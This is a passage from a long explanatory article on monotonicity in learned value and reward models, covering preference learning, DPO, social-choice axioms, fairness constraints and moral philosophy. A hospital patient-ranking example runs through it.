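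For two options, Fageot and colleagues prove that a weighted sum is safe only if the options are identical or

x_A · x_B ≤ the smaller of x_A · x_A and x_B · x_B

where the dot means multiplying the two options' values feature by feature and adding up. In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. A patient with severity 5 and wait 2 and another with severity 4 and wait 4 pass the test, by 28 to 29. But the test fails whenever all values are positive and one patient is higher on both features. With a single feature, the guarantee requires that the options take at most one positive value, one negative value and zero, so a severity scale with five levels cannot have it.

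Not every violation is a mistake. If the judgement had been that B, the sicker patient, should go first, β₁ would have risen to 0.40 and raised A's score, even though A lost. That seems a sensible inference, because if severity counts, A, who is mildly ill, should also move up relative to C, who isn't ill at all. Models that learn through shared features generalise in this way. A sign constraint would prevent the first result, because β₁ could not fall below zero, but a weight that was already positive could still shrink.

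Fageot and colleagues worry most about how people will respond. Someone who sees their honest judgement backfire may stop using the system, ask to withdraw the judgement or start answering tactically, as some voters do. For example, a doctor who wants A ahead of both B and C would get A above C by lying about how A compares with B. The doctor could instead compare A with C directly, but nobody can compare every pair. Fageot, Bareilles and another co-author of both 2025 papers are affiliated with Tournesol, which scores online videos from people's comparisons. Its contributors could well notice such effects.

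### Preference training in language models

Language models show a similar problem under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's score for a response depends on how much more likely the response has become since training began. Two groups cited by Bareilles and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO can make the preferred response less likely.

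Training on a comparison can make the preferred response less likely even when it has the intended effect on the pair. Suppose the preferred response had a probability of 20% and the rejected one 10%, and after training they have 15% and 5%. The preferred response has gone from twice to three times as likely as the rejected one, but the pair has lost 10 percentage points of probability to responses that nobody judged.

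Bareilles and colleagues looked for the effect in Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of each. They trained each model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements of responses, and recorded the scores of the preferred and rejected responses before and after each training step. The preferred response's score sometimes fell instead of rising, and the rejected response's score sometimes rose instead of falling. Base models tended to behave better than the tuned versions, though Bareilles and colleagues call this pattern far from robust. They show the changes as curves but do not report how often the scores moved the wrong way.

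### Which versions of the property hold?

Bareilles and colleagues distinguish several things that "moving the right way" could mean after a judgement that A is better than B:

| Version | Requirement | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | A's lead over B does not shrink | Locally, for a broad class of learners |
| Single score | A's score does not fall and B's does not rise | Under a demanding condition on how options influence each other |
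| Fully pairwise | A's lead over every other option does not shrink | When each option has its own separate score |
| Probability | A does not become less likely and B does not become more likely | Whenever the fully pairwise version holds, if probabilities follow from scores in the usual way |

The fully pairwise version is closest to what users care about, because a fall in A's score matters only if A's score also falls relative to another option's.

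Each version can also be local or global. A local guarantee covers a new judgement with a very small weight, added when the learner is already at a minimum of its loss. A global guarantee covers any number of judgements of any weight.

The proof of local pairwise monotonicity asks how the minimum moves. Let g be the gradient of A's lead over B, which is the direction in parameter space that widens the lead fastest. Let H be the matrix of the loss's curvatures at the minimum. A new judgement with a small weight ε pulls the parameters along g with a force εα, where α is positive because the loss always rewards a larger lead. The minimum therefore shifts by about εα H⁻¹g, and A's lead changes by about

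εα gᵀH⁻¹g

At a strict minimum, the loss curves upwards in every direction, so this quantity is positive unless g is zero. The curvature can make the shift point in a different direction from g, but never so different that the lead shrinks.

A's score, whose gradient is g_A, changes by εα g_Aᵀ H⁻¹(g_A − g_B). This change can be negative, because the push that lowers B's score may lower A's score by more than the push on A's score raises it. In the two-feature example, H is the identity matrix, g_A is (1, 0) and g_B is (2, 0), so A's score changes by −εα, B's by −2εα, and A's lead over B by εα.

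The theorem requires a smooth loss that always falls as the lead grows. DPO satisfies this, but a method called IPO does not, because it pulls the lead towards 1. Under IPO, feedback that A is better than B can shrink a lead that was already above 1. If the score is a weighted sum, the loss is convex and there is a suitable penalty on large weights, the guarantee becomes global, because many small changes in the right direction add up to a large one.

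Language models in training are rarely at a strict minimum, so Bareilles and colleagues also analyse a single small training step on one comparison. The step widens A's lead, but it raises A's score only if g_A · g_A is larger than g_A · g_B. If two responses share much of their wording, g_A · g_B is probably large, which would fit what happened to the Llama models. A general guarantee for single scores would require a similar condition on every pair of possible responses, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Bareilles and colleagues consider such a guarantee highly unlikely for language models.

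### Spreading judgements over a similarity graph

The Bradley–Terry model is monotone in feedback when every option has its own score, because a judgement about A and B then doesn't move any shared weight. But an option that nobody has compared keeps a score of zero. Fageot and colleagues wanted a learner that generalises to such options and remains monotone.

Their model gives option a the score θ_a, a weighted sum of its features with weights β, and minimises

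(1 / 2σ²) × Σ β² + ½ Σ w_ab (θ_a − θ_b)² + Σ [Φ(θ_a − θ_b) − r(θ_a − θ_b)]

The first sum keeps the weights small. The second is the smoothness penalty on similar options, where w_ab is the strength of the link between a and b in a similarity graph. The third runs over the judgements, where r measures how strongly someone preferred a to b, for instance from −1 to 1. Φ is a convex function that depends on how answers vary when two options are equally good. For plain choices between two options, the third sum is the Bradley–Terry misfit on a different scale.

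Fageot and colleagues compare the process to the flow of heat. Scores are temperatures, and a judgement that favours A over B is a pump that moves heat from B to A. Links in the graph conduct heat, and the penalty on large weights lets heat leak away. Some heat may flow back from A to B, but the pump cannot leave A colder than it was.

For example, suppose patients A, B and C have separate scores, and A is linked to C with strength 1. If the pump has a fixed strength of 1 and σ is 1, the scores settle at 0.67 for A, 0.33 for C and −1 for B. C's score rises because C resembles A, even though C appears in no comparison, but it rises less than A's.

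The proof replaces heat with a random walk that moves along the links until it stops. A push on B changes A's score in proportion to the chance that a walk from B ends at A. To end at A, the walk must first reach A, and from then on it has the same chance of ending there as a walk that started at A. So a push on B never changes A's score more than an equal push on A does.

Features can break this picture, as A = (1, 0) and B = (2, 0) did. Fageot and colleagues call features that preserve it a diffusion embedding. To test for this, let X be the matrix of dot products between all pairs of options. For every λ > 0, the inverse of X + λI must have no positive entries off the diagonal, and each diagonal entry must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A and B fail at λ = 0.5, because B's row of the inverse is proportional to (−2, 1.5) and its diagonal entry, 1.5,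 is less than 2. If the features pass, the learner is monotone in feedback for any similarity graph.

One-hot features, which record only an option's membership in one of several separate groups, pass the test. For example, a video's score can be the sum of a score for its channel and a score for the video itself. A hospital could score each patient in the same way, by adding a score for the diagnosis to a score for the individual patient. A judgement between patients with different diagnoses would then also change the scores of other patients with those diagnoses, while a judgement between two patients with the same diagnosis would change only their two scores, unless the graph linked them to other patients.

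Using two groupings together can break the guarantee, even if each is safe alone. Fageot and colleagues give an example with five options in which favouring one option over another lowers the favoured option's score. The hospital could therefore lose the guarantee by scoring both diagnosis and referring clinic. Adding a large enough separate score for each option restores the guarantee for any given set of comparisons and links, but the more of an option's score is separate, the less the learner can generalise.

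For severity and waiting time, the hospital could treat each of the 25 combinations of levels as one group and link neighbouring groups. These links would not make the score rise with severity, but the hospital could add an order constraint between groups to do so. The guarantee would probably still hold, because the constraint acts like a rigid link when two scores are equal, but Fageot and colleagues do not analyse this case.

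The experiments used only synthetic data. With random features, the guarantee held much less often as options outnumbered features, and adding separate scores made it hold more often. In a test with 25 options and 500 comparisons, a model with both features and separate scores had lower prediction error than a model with only one of the two. In another test, with 20 options in 10 groups, a model that was given the groups needed far fewer comparisons to reach a given accuracy.

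These results are somewhat biased towards the new model, because the data came from the same kind of model and the learner knew the true noise distribution. Neither accuracy test used a similarity graph, and the first used random features, for which the guarantee often doesn't hold. It is still unknown how much the guarantee reduces accuracy on real judgements.

### When the model reverses a unanimous judgement

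Voting theorists have long studied requirements of this kind, which they call axioms. One axiom, winner monotonicity, requires that the winning option still win if a voter moves it up their ranking. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) apply such axioms to reward learning. They treat each person as a voter who ranks options by a weighted sum of features, and the learner must produce one weighted sum for everyone.

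One axiom, Pareto optimality, requires the learned reward to rank A above B if every voter does. Another, pairwise majority consistency, requires the learner to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and a weighted sum can produce it.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that minimising any of the common convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can violate both axioms. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found an incorrect value in the proof but say it can be corrected and the result stands.

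A hospital example shows how this happens. It adapts a construction from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Two-thirds of the doctors rank patients by severity alone and one-third by waiting time alone. All of them rank these four patients, and the learner fits a weighted sum with the Bradley–Terry loss:

| Patient | Severity | Weeks waited | Learned score, relative to P |
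|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Q | 41 | 61 | −0.05 |
| R | 42 | 48 | 0.30 |
| S | 80 | 2 | 0.81 |

Q is sicker than P and has waited longer, so every doctor puts Q first, but the model puts P first. The best-fitting weights are −0.022 per point of severity and −0.029 per week of waiting, although no doctor counts severity or waiting time against a patient.

The negative weights come from the disputed pairs. Two-thirds of the doctors prefer R to P, so the model should score R clearly higher, but R is only two points sicker. R has waited 12 weeks less, so a negative weight on waiting produces the gap. That weight alone would put S much too far ahead, and a negative weight on severity compensates. P and Q are so similar that getting their order wrong barely worsens the fit.

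Requiring both weights to be non-negative solves the problem here. The best fit then has a weight of 0.019 on severity and zero on waiting, which ranks Q above P and agrees with the majority on every pair. More generally, if each voter cares about one feature and the model has no negative weights, an option that is better on every feature always scores at least as high as the other. Hollender and Kraiczy treat the principles in a constitution as the voters. Gaebler and colleagues' sign-constrained rubric has this guarantee for the behaviours it scores. The guarantee is weaker if voters combine features in different ways, because they may agree on pairs where neither option is better on every feature.

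Counting the unanimous judgement three times is also enough to put Q first. Bareilles and colleagues' global guarantee means that extra weight on this judgement can only move Q's lead in the right direction, but the hospital would have to know which judgement to emphasise.

### Other ways to satisfy the axioms

When each option has its own score, the Bradley–Terry model is monotone in feedback, and it respects unanimous judgements if voters compare every pair. The failures of both properties therefore come from making options share weights, which a reward model must do to score new responses.

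Ge, Halpern and colleagues first tried a loss that counts only the majority's choice on each pair. This ensures majority consistency, but they prove that no rule based only on majority choices can always respect unanimity if its output must be a weighted sum. They then adapted Copeland's rule, a voting method that ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Their version fills the ranking from the top, and at each place it picks the option with the most victories among those that still allow some weighted sum to produce the ranking so far and respect every unanimous judgement. It satisfies majority consistency, unanimity and winner monotonicity. However, it requires the majority's choice on each pair, and most preference datasets contain only a few comparisons per person. The researchers present it as theory, not as a tested replacement for current training.

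Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training and ask whether a more flexible model would help. They prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, within suitable limits on the parameters. The counterexamples need more options as the model grows. The polynomial construction, for example, needs 4 options for a weighted sum and 14 for a polynomial of degree three. A flexible model could therefore satisfy unanimity on a small dataset, but no fixed size guarantees it on every dataset. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and transformers, the architecture of most language models.

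Changing the data is more promising. Each comparison is a vector from the worse option's features to the better one's, so it has a direction and a length. In the hospital example, all the disputed comparisons point roughly towards more severity and less waiting, and most are long, while the only unanimous one is short. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a weighted sum trained with any of a broad class of losses respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, they have equal lengths, and at least two voters differ.

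The proof relies on symmetry. With uniform data, a voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the size of the weight vector and its angle to the voter's own. If the learned weights reversed a unanimous preference, the learner could turn them closer to every voter at once without changing their size, reducing every voter's loss. Uniform directions are not enough for this result if lengths vary, and majority consistency can fail even with equal lengths. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is always desirable, because a shift from 49% to 51% support could force the learner to switch completely from one group's weights to the other's.

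The builder can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling the difference between each pair's features before training. In the hospital example, rescaling alone puts Q ahead of P if a point of severity counts as the same distance as a week. Covering all directions is harder, particularly with the many features a language model uses, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons it would take.

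Nasipuri and colleagues instead allow an individual correction to each option's weighted sum, and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. This total measures how far people's judgements are from what a weighted sum can express. But new responses have no corrections, so a deployed reward has to use the weighted sum alone. A second version therefore also penalises the weighted sum for each unanimous or majority judgement it gets wrong. On a real dataset that records each annotator's choices, this version's weighted sum had only 16% fewer violations than one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

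## Do moral norms and human values have these shapes?

None of the doctors counted severity or waiting time against a patient, so requiring non-negative weights kept the model from contradicting them. If some doctors had counted either factor against a patient, the constraint would have misrepresented their views. A constraint therefore helps only if the values behind people's judgements have the shape it imposes.

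### Norms that have a direction

Wang and Gupta argue that a builder can write many familiar norms as monotonicity constraints. They describe two kinds: a decision should not penalise good attributes, such as a student's grades, and it should favour the less fortunate when two people are otherwise equal. In their examples, fines never fall as a car stays illegally parked for longer, first offenders never get harsher penalties than repeat offenders, and babysitters never earn less for working more hours.

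To find out what such constraints cost, Wang and Gupta fitted the same kind of additive model with and without them:

| Task | Features | Constraints | Measure on test data | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 2 | 2 | Accuracy | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit card default | 2 | 1 | Accuracy | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit card default | 24 | 6 | Accuracy | 82.02% | 80.86% |
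| School funding requests | 2 | 2 | AUC | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| School funding requests | 28 | 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 |

AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random successful request above a random unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The unconstrained bar exam model was trained on the same 19,064 students as the neural network that favoured lower grades, and it too penalised some students for a higher grade average. The constraints removed this fault and raised accuracy by 0.08 percentage points, or about four students in the test set. But 94.86% of all the students passed, so a model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been about as accurate. Accuracy on this task could therefore hardly have shown whether the constraints did any harm.

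The funding data cover 619,327 requests that American teachers posted on a donation website. With two features, the unconstrained model gave schools at the second-highest of four poverty levels lower scores than schools one level richer. It also ranked projects that reached 30 to 100 students above projects that reached more. The constraints stopped the model from scoring a request lower because the school was poorer or the project reached more students. They did not lower AUC or reverse the true record of success for schools or projects.

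Only the larger credit model lost accuracy. Wang and Gupta attribute the loss to chance, since accuracy on the training data barely changed. But if both models were tested on the same 6,000 cases, the gap is about 70 people, which is a lot to attribute to chance.

None of these figures can show that a norm is correct, because the data record who passed, who defaulted and whose project succeeded, not what anyone deserved. Wang and Gupta point out that a good constraint may even lower accuracy if the data are biased. For example, if recruiters have marked down older candidates, the ratings they gave will be lower for people with very long experience, and a model constrained never to penalise experience will fit those ratings less well.

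### A fair rule for individuals can still disadvantage a group

Suppose the hospital wants to favour patients from poor districts. It gives them 10 points more than equally ill patients from rich districts:

| | Severely ill | Mildly ill | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor district | 60 points (20% of patients) | 20 points (80% of patients) | 28 |
| Rich district | 50 points (80% of patients) | 10 points (20% of patients) | 42 |

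Poorer patients score higher at each level of illness but 14 points lower on average, because a smaller share of the poorer patients on the list are severely ill. This might happen if doctors in poor districts referred fewer of their severely ill patients. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Monotonicity applies to comparisons between patients who are alike in every other respect, so it cannot prevent the reversal.

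Wang and Gupta prove a limit on how large the reversal can be. If scores are never negative, the average for the group that the constraint disfavours is at most C times the average for the group it favours, where C is the largest ratio between the two groups' shares of any type of patient. Here, 80% of the richer patients and 20% of the poorer ones are severely ill, so C is 4. The richer patients' average therefore cannot exceed 4 times the poorer patients' average of 28, which is 112.

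The actual figure of 42 is far below that limit, but a monotone model can reach the limit. If every severely ill patient scored 50 and everyone else scored 0, the averages would be 40 and 10. The bound is more useful when the groups are similar: with 55% and 45% severely ill, C is only 1.22.

The bound needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. The hospital could instead apply the bound to each patient's chance of getting a slot. The bound also weakens as features are added, because finer descriptions reveal larger differences between groups. On the funding data, Wang and Gupta measured the largest amount by which a richer group's selection rate exceeded a poorer group's. The constraints cut this gap from 0.70 to 0.02 percentage points with two features, but only from 0.75 to 0.26 with 28.

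Replacing a model with the nearest monotone one cannot widen the gap in favour of the richest group over the poorest, but it can widen gaps between groups in the middle. In one of Wang and Gupta's examples, such a gap grows from 0.85 to 1.2.

Equal averages do not guarantee fair treatment of individuals. Wang and Gupta imagine a team that accepts only men above a certain height and women below it. If that height splits both groups in half, men and women have equal chances overall, yet at every height the team rejects everyone of one sex. A hospital that wants to be fair to both individuals and groups needs a separate constraint for each.

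### Reasons that change direction

Some philosophers, the best known being Jonathan Dancy, deny that a moral consideration must always count the same way. Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, centers this view on the holism of reasons, which holds that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even count the opposite way. Monotonicity requires that a feature's effect never change direction, whatever the other inputs are, so holism threatens it directly.

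In his earlier work, Dancy argued for holism mainly from examples. Since 2000, he has tended to argue instead that other kinds of reason, such as reasons for belief, are plainly holistic, and that it would be strange if moral reasons worked differently. The examples test monotonicity more directly. Those below come from his encyclopedia entry and from *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout that collects his cases:

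| Feature of an act | Usual effect | Unusual case | Effect in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives the person pleasure | Counts for the act | A boy enjoys squashing worms | Counts against it |
| It is illegal | Counts against the act | The act is a protest against an intrusive law | Counts for it |
| It causes someone pain | Counts against the act | Satan, who suffers at every right act | None |
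| It returns a book to its lender | Counts for the act | The lender stole the book from a library | None |
| It keeps a promise | Counts for the act | Someone forced the person to promise | None |

Only the worms and the protest contradict monotonicity. The constraint lets the score stay level as a feature rises, so a consideration can stop counting without violating it. In the hospital's case, weeks of waiting might count for nothing if the patient had asked to postpone the operation. That would be holism, but the score would still never fall as the wait grew. According to a review of Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles*, the controversy has centred on his further claim that a reason can become an opposite reason.

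The handout describes ways to resist the reversals. A utilitarian who values only pleasure can say that the boy's enjoyment makes the act slightly better, and that our distaste is a judgement of the boy. Others say that only basic reasons have a fixed direction. Illegality might matter only because breaking a law usually harms people or treats them unfairly. In that case, illegality could count for or against an act, even though harm always counts against it.

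The most widely applicable reply is that Dancy has described the feature too coarsely. Let p be the amount of pleasure, and let m be 1 if the pleasure comes from another creature's suffering and 0 otherwise. The score is not monotone in p, but it can rise with p × (1 − m), the innocent pleasure, and fall with p × m, the cruel pleasure. Gaebler and colleagues did something similar when they split feedback that could be too harsh or too soft into two rubric items.

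Dancy objects that the longer description is no longer a reason. On his view, the fact that nobody forced you to make a promise only enables the promise to be a reason, and is not a reason to keep it. This distinction matters less for a value model than for a theory of reasons, because the model has to produce the right score but does not have to separate reasons from the conditions under which they apply.

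His other objection, which is more serious for the hospital, is that each exception may have exceptions of its own, so the description could grow until it includes everything about the case. But according to the handout, it is hard to think of more than three or four relevant conditions for any of Dancy's examples. Four yes-or-no conditions would still create 16 contexts, and the hospital would have to know whether the feature raises or lowers the score in each. If it got them all right, the constraint would exclude as much as before. Knowing only that each context had some consistent direction would still exclude a lot, because five levels with different scores can come in 120 orders, and only two of these rise or fall throughout.

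Holism is also a claim about what is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that it allows that some considerations in fact count the same way in every case. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Cullity discusses a weaker view on which some considerations vary in direction while others never do. Either position is compatible with a constraint on severity that holds for all the patients the hospital will ever see. Some particularists also accept that pain is bad by default, so that only the exceptions need explaining, and a soft constraint fits that idea better than a hard one.

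A more radical form of particularism rejects every value model, with or without constraints. Dancy doubts that any finite rule can combine the reasons in a case into a verdict, and a value model is such a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Selim Berker replies that this position undermines itself, because a reason is something that counts in favour of an act, and it is hard to explain what that means if no rule connects reasons with verdicts.

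### Wholes that are not the sum of their parts

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, and he called the exceptions organic unities. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Campbell Brown, 2020) gives everyday examples. A knife and fork are much more useful together than apart, and tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish.

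A common style of moral argument seems to ignore such cases. James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his cousin and another who finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Neither man seems worse, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in euthanasia either. Brown explains that Kagan (1988) objected in *The additive fallacy* that arguments like this assume value is additive, when a difference that doesn't matter in one setting might matter a great deal in another.

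An additive value model makes the same assumption. If a difference in waiting time doesn't affect how it ranks two patients whom surgery would barely help, the same difference can't affect how it ranks two who would benefit greatly. A monotone lattice can let the difference matter in the second case but not the first. Monotonicity keeps the direction of an effect the same across settings but lets its size vary, so Kagan's objection doesn't refute monotonicity.

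The knife and fork example is also consistent with monotonicity, since adding a fork never makes a place setting worse. Models such as the Choquet integral can represent this kind of interaction. The disgusting dish violates monotonicity because adding a tasty ingredient makes it worse.

Brown discusses a moral example with the same structure, a view inspired by Kant on which happiness improves the life of a virtuous person but makes things worse when a vicious person enjoys it. Some illustrative values are:

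| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 4 |
| Vicious | −2 | 0 |

Happiness adds 6 in the top row and subtracts 2 in the bottom row, so no model that is monotone in happiness can match the table. The encyclopedia attributes another reading of Kant to two of Dancy's critics. On their reading, happiness counts in favour of an act when pursuing it is compatible with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. This version is monotone in happiness. The two readings differ only in whether the happiness of the wicked is worthless or bad, but a builder would have to choose between them before imposing monotonicity.

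### Can redescription make any constraint true?

If a builder can always make a constraint hold by redefining the features, the constraint may not exclude anything. Brown shows that this is nearly true of additivity.

He treats the parts of a situation as propositions and notes that they must not overlap. If the value of "X and Y" were always the value of X plus the value of Y, then "X and X" would be worth twice as much as X. But "X and X" is the same proposition as X, so everything would have to be worth zero. When the parts do not overlap, almost any set of values for whole situations has an additive counterpart.

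The table above can be made additive with four parts, each of which rules out one combination:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Not both virtuous and happy | −6 |
| Not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
| Not both vicious and unhappy | 4 |
| Not both vicious and happy | 6 |

A virtuous, happy person satisfies every part except the top one, which gives 0 + 4 + 6 = 10. A vicious, happy person satisfies every part except the bottom one, which gives −6 + 0 + 4 = −2. The sums for the other two cases are also correct. But there are as many parts as situations, and we had to know the value of every situation before we could assign values to the parts, so we have learned nothing about Kant's view from additivity.

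Brown concludes that additivity matters only when at least some parts can exist on their own, as a bicycle's pedal can. The situation of being "not both virtuous and happy" cannot exist on its own, because anyone in it is also in one of the other three.

Monotonicity becomes empty in the same way if the hospital gives every combination of severity, waiting time and age its own feature and chooses each feature's sign after seeing the judgements. It is also empty if a feature already contains the verdict, as "deserved priority" does. Any score rises with deserved priority, but two doctors who disagree about a patient will also disagree about how much priority the patient deserves.

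By contrast, the doctors could agree on a patient's severity and expected benefit while disagreeing about who should go first. A redescribed feature keeps its content if people can measure it without settling the ranking, and if the builder sets its direction before looking at the data. "Pleasure from another creature's suffering" meets these conditions reasonably well, unlike "unjustified pleasure".

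The hospital's severity constraint also passes if the model has a separate input for expected benefit. Without that input, the exception for patients beyond help is a real violation of monotonicity in the hospital's model, even if a better description would remove the violation.

### Can a gain to one person make things worse?

The hospital could also use a value model to compare whole plans, scoring each by the quality of life it gives every patient. Monotonicity then means that raising one patient's quality of life, with everyone else's unchanged, never lowers the plan's score. This plausible requirement can conflict with the view that inequality is bad in itself.

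Suppose one plan leaves two patients at 50 each and another leaves them at 80 and 50. The second is less equal, so an egalitarian may think it worse in one respect. Critics find this hard to accept because it implies that lowering the first patient to 50 would make things better in that respect, even though it would help nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

A score can express the egalitarian's concern by subtracting a penalty for the gap:

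score = total quality of life − k × gap

The equal plan scores 100 and the unequal one scores 130 − 30k. The unequal plan therefore scores higher if k is 0.5 (115) but lower if k is 2 (70). In this two-person example, the overall score is monotone in each patient's quality of life if k is at most 1. An egalitarian can therefore hold that a gain makes a plan worse in one respect and still accept monotonicity overall. They have to reject it only if they would sometimes prefer the levelled-down plan.

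Diminishing returns are another way to favour the worse off. If the score is the sum of the square roots of the patients' quality of life, a gain from 50 to 60 adds 0.67, while a gain from 80 to 90 adds 0.54. No gain counts against a plan in any respect, because the score has no term for inequality.

How inequality arises may also matter. Suppose the hospital opens extra beds for patients who would otherwise get no care, and these patients end up less well than the existing ones. Inequality increases, but nobody has lost anything. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* examines a puzzling passage in which Derek Parfit treats inequality as a bad feature of such a case but denies that it makes the outcome worse. One possible reading separates the value a feature has in itself from its value in a comparison. A builder could respect Parfit's verdict by penalising inequality only when someone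 is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Inequality would then sometimes have no effect on a plan's score, but it would never raise it.

### Priorities and thresholds

A lexical priority ranks options by one consideration and uses another only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only when the first letters match. The hospital might always treat the sicker patient first and consider waiting time only when two patients are equally ill. Dancy notes in his encyclopedia entry that some people rank moral principles this way, while others leave conflicts between them to judgement.

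Lexical priority is monotone in both features, but it conflicts with continuity. Suppose patient X has severity 70 and has not waited, while patient Y has waited a year. X goes first if Y's severity is even slightly below 70, but Y goes first if it is exactly 70. A continuous score cannot do this, because Y's score would have to stay below X's at every severity under 70 and then jump above it at 70.

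If severity and waiting time are continuous, no numerical score can represent the rule. Each level of severity would need its own range of scores, from the patient with no wait to the one with the longest wait, and these ranges could not overlap. Each range would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more levels of severity than fractions.

With whole points of severity from 0 to 100 and whole weeks from 0 to 52, the score 53 × severity + weeks works in every case, because one point of severity outweighs the longest possible difference in waiting. If the hospital recorded severity to a tenth of a point, the weight would have to rise from 53 to 530, even though the patients and the rule had not changed. A limit on the slope would therefore allow or forbid the rule depending on how finely the hospital measured severity.

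One reply is that strict lexical priority is implausible when differences are tiny. It is hard to justify making someone wait another year because their severity was 69.9 instead of 70, particularly since no doctor can measure severity that precisely. The rule is easier to defend if the hospital groups severity into a few broad bands, treats higher bands first and uses waiting time within each band. But then a small change in health can move a patient near the edge of a band past many others, so the score, though still monotone, is still not smooth.

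The same holds for moral thresholds in general. A rule that some harm matters only above a certain level, or that a right gives way only when enough is at stake, puts a step in the score. A step in the expected direction violates smoothness but not monotonicity.

### What shapes do people's judgements have?

Kidney allocation studies suggest that thresholds are common. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and why. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear transformations of a patient's features. The sample is so small that, even if it had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

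Some participants, for example, considered whether a patient had any dependents but ignored how many. Their implied curve rises from zero dependents to one and is flat after that, so it is monotone and has diminishing returns. A higher threshold would break diminishing returns. If people cared only whether a patient had at least three dependents, the third would add more than the first two combined.

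In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a model that can learn such habits separately for each person. An editing rule first transforms each feature, for instance by ignoring it, applying a threshold or taking its logarithm. A second rule then combines the edited features to choose between the two patients. If each feature has its own editing rule, and the second rule adds up the edited features and applies the Bradley–Terry formula, the result is the additive model with one curve per feature.

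They derive this structure from axioms about choice. Under one axiom, the effect of changing two features together depends only on the effects of changing each alone, which excludes most of Moore's organic unities. A weaker version allows them by letting some features set the context in which others are edited. Having dependents might then matter for young patients but not for old ones. The weaker version also allows a feature's effect to change direction between contexts, and monotone rules are a special case that requires further assumptions.

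The models predicted people's choices in kidney decisions at least as well as earlier approaches. This is some evidence that people's judgments follow thresholds and curves, but models with different rules can make the same predictions, so accuracy alone cannot show how people decide.

Some of the rules people report do not fit any value model. Several of Keswani and colleagues' participants gave patients points for favourable attributes. A simple version of this, which Cousins and colleagues list among the possible rules for the second step, counts how many features favour each patient. Consider three patients:

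| Patient | Severity | Waiting time | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on severity and benefit, B beats C on severity and waiting time, and C beats A on waiting time and benefit. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the rule also violates one of Cousins and colleagues' axioms, a form of transitivity. But the rule is still monotonic in all three features, because increasing a patient's severity, benefit or waiting time never makes them lose a comparison they would otherwise have won. People's choices can therefore be monotonic even when they don't follow any score.

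Clear reversals are rarer in this evidence. The best example is still age, whose effect on priority tended to reverse for deafness in the Dutch survey. No comparable result shows people giving lower priority to someone who has waited longer when severity and benefit are equal.

The shape of someone's judgements may also be unstable. Four of Keswani and colleagues' 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty or lacked confidence in their decisions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares language models' choices with people's, cautions that its human data come mainly from Western, educated and wealthy populations. It also notes that answers can depend on wording, and that simplified dilemmas leave out medical compatibility and logistics.

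A reported threshold could also be either a value or a shortcut. Someone who ignores the number of dependents may think it makes no moral difference, or may care about it but find it too much effort to weigh along with everything else. Both people would make the same choices, so this is another case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling values from mistakes. Keswani and colleagues want models to capture considered rules and set aside noise in how people apply them, but the same threshold could be either a considered rule or noise. Asking people whether they would still ignore the number after more thought could help to show which it is.

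## What happens when a constraint may be wrong?

A hospital that is unsure whether severity should always raise the score can fit its model with and without the constraint and see how much the accuracy changes. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, the December 2025 benchmark on credit data, makes this comparison for boosted trees on five public datasets. It also reverses the constraints to measure how much worse the models perform when the direction is wrong.

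### The cost of right and wrong directions

The models predict which borrowers will default or which companies will go bankrupt. The benchmark constrains only features with a clear effect on risk. For example, a longer payment delay can never lower the predicted risk, and a higher credit score can never raise it. The benchmark recommends leaving age unconstrained because its effect on risk is often U-shaped.

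The cost of a set of constraints is the percentage by which they lower AUC on new cases. These are the figures for XGBoost, the only library on which the benchmark tried reversed directions:

| Dataset | Cases | Constrained features | Cost of expected directions | Cost of reversed directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German consumer credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
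| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
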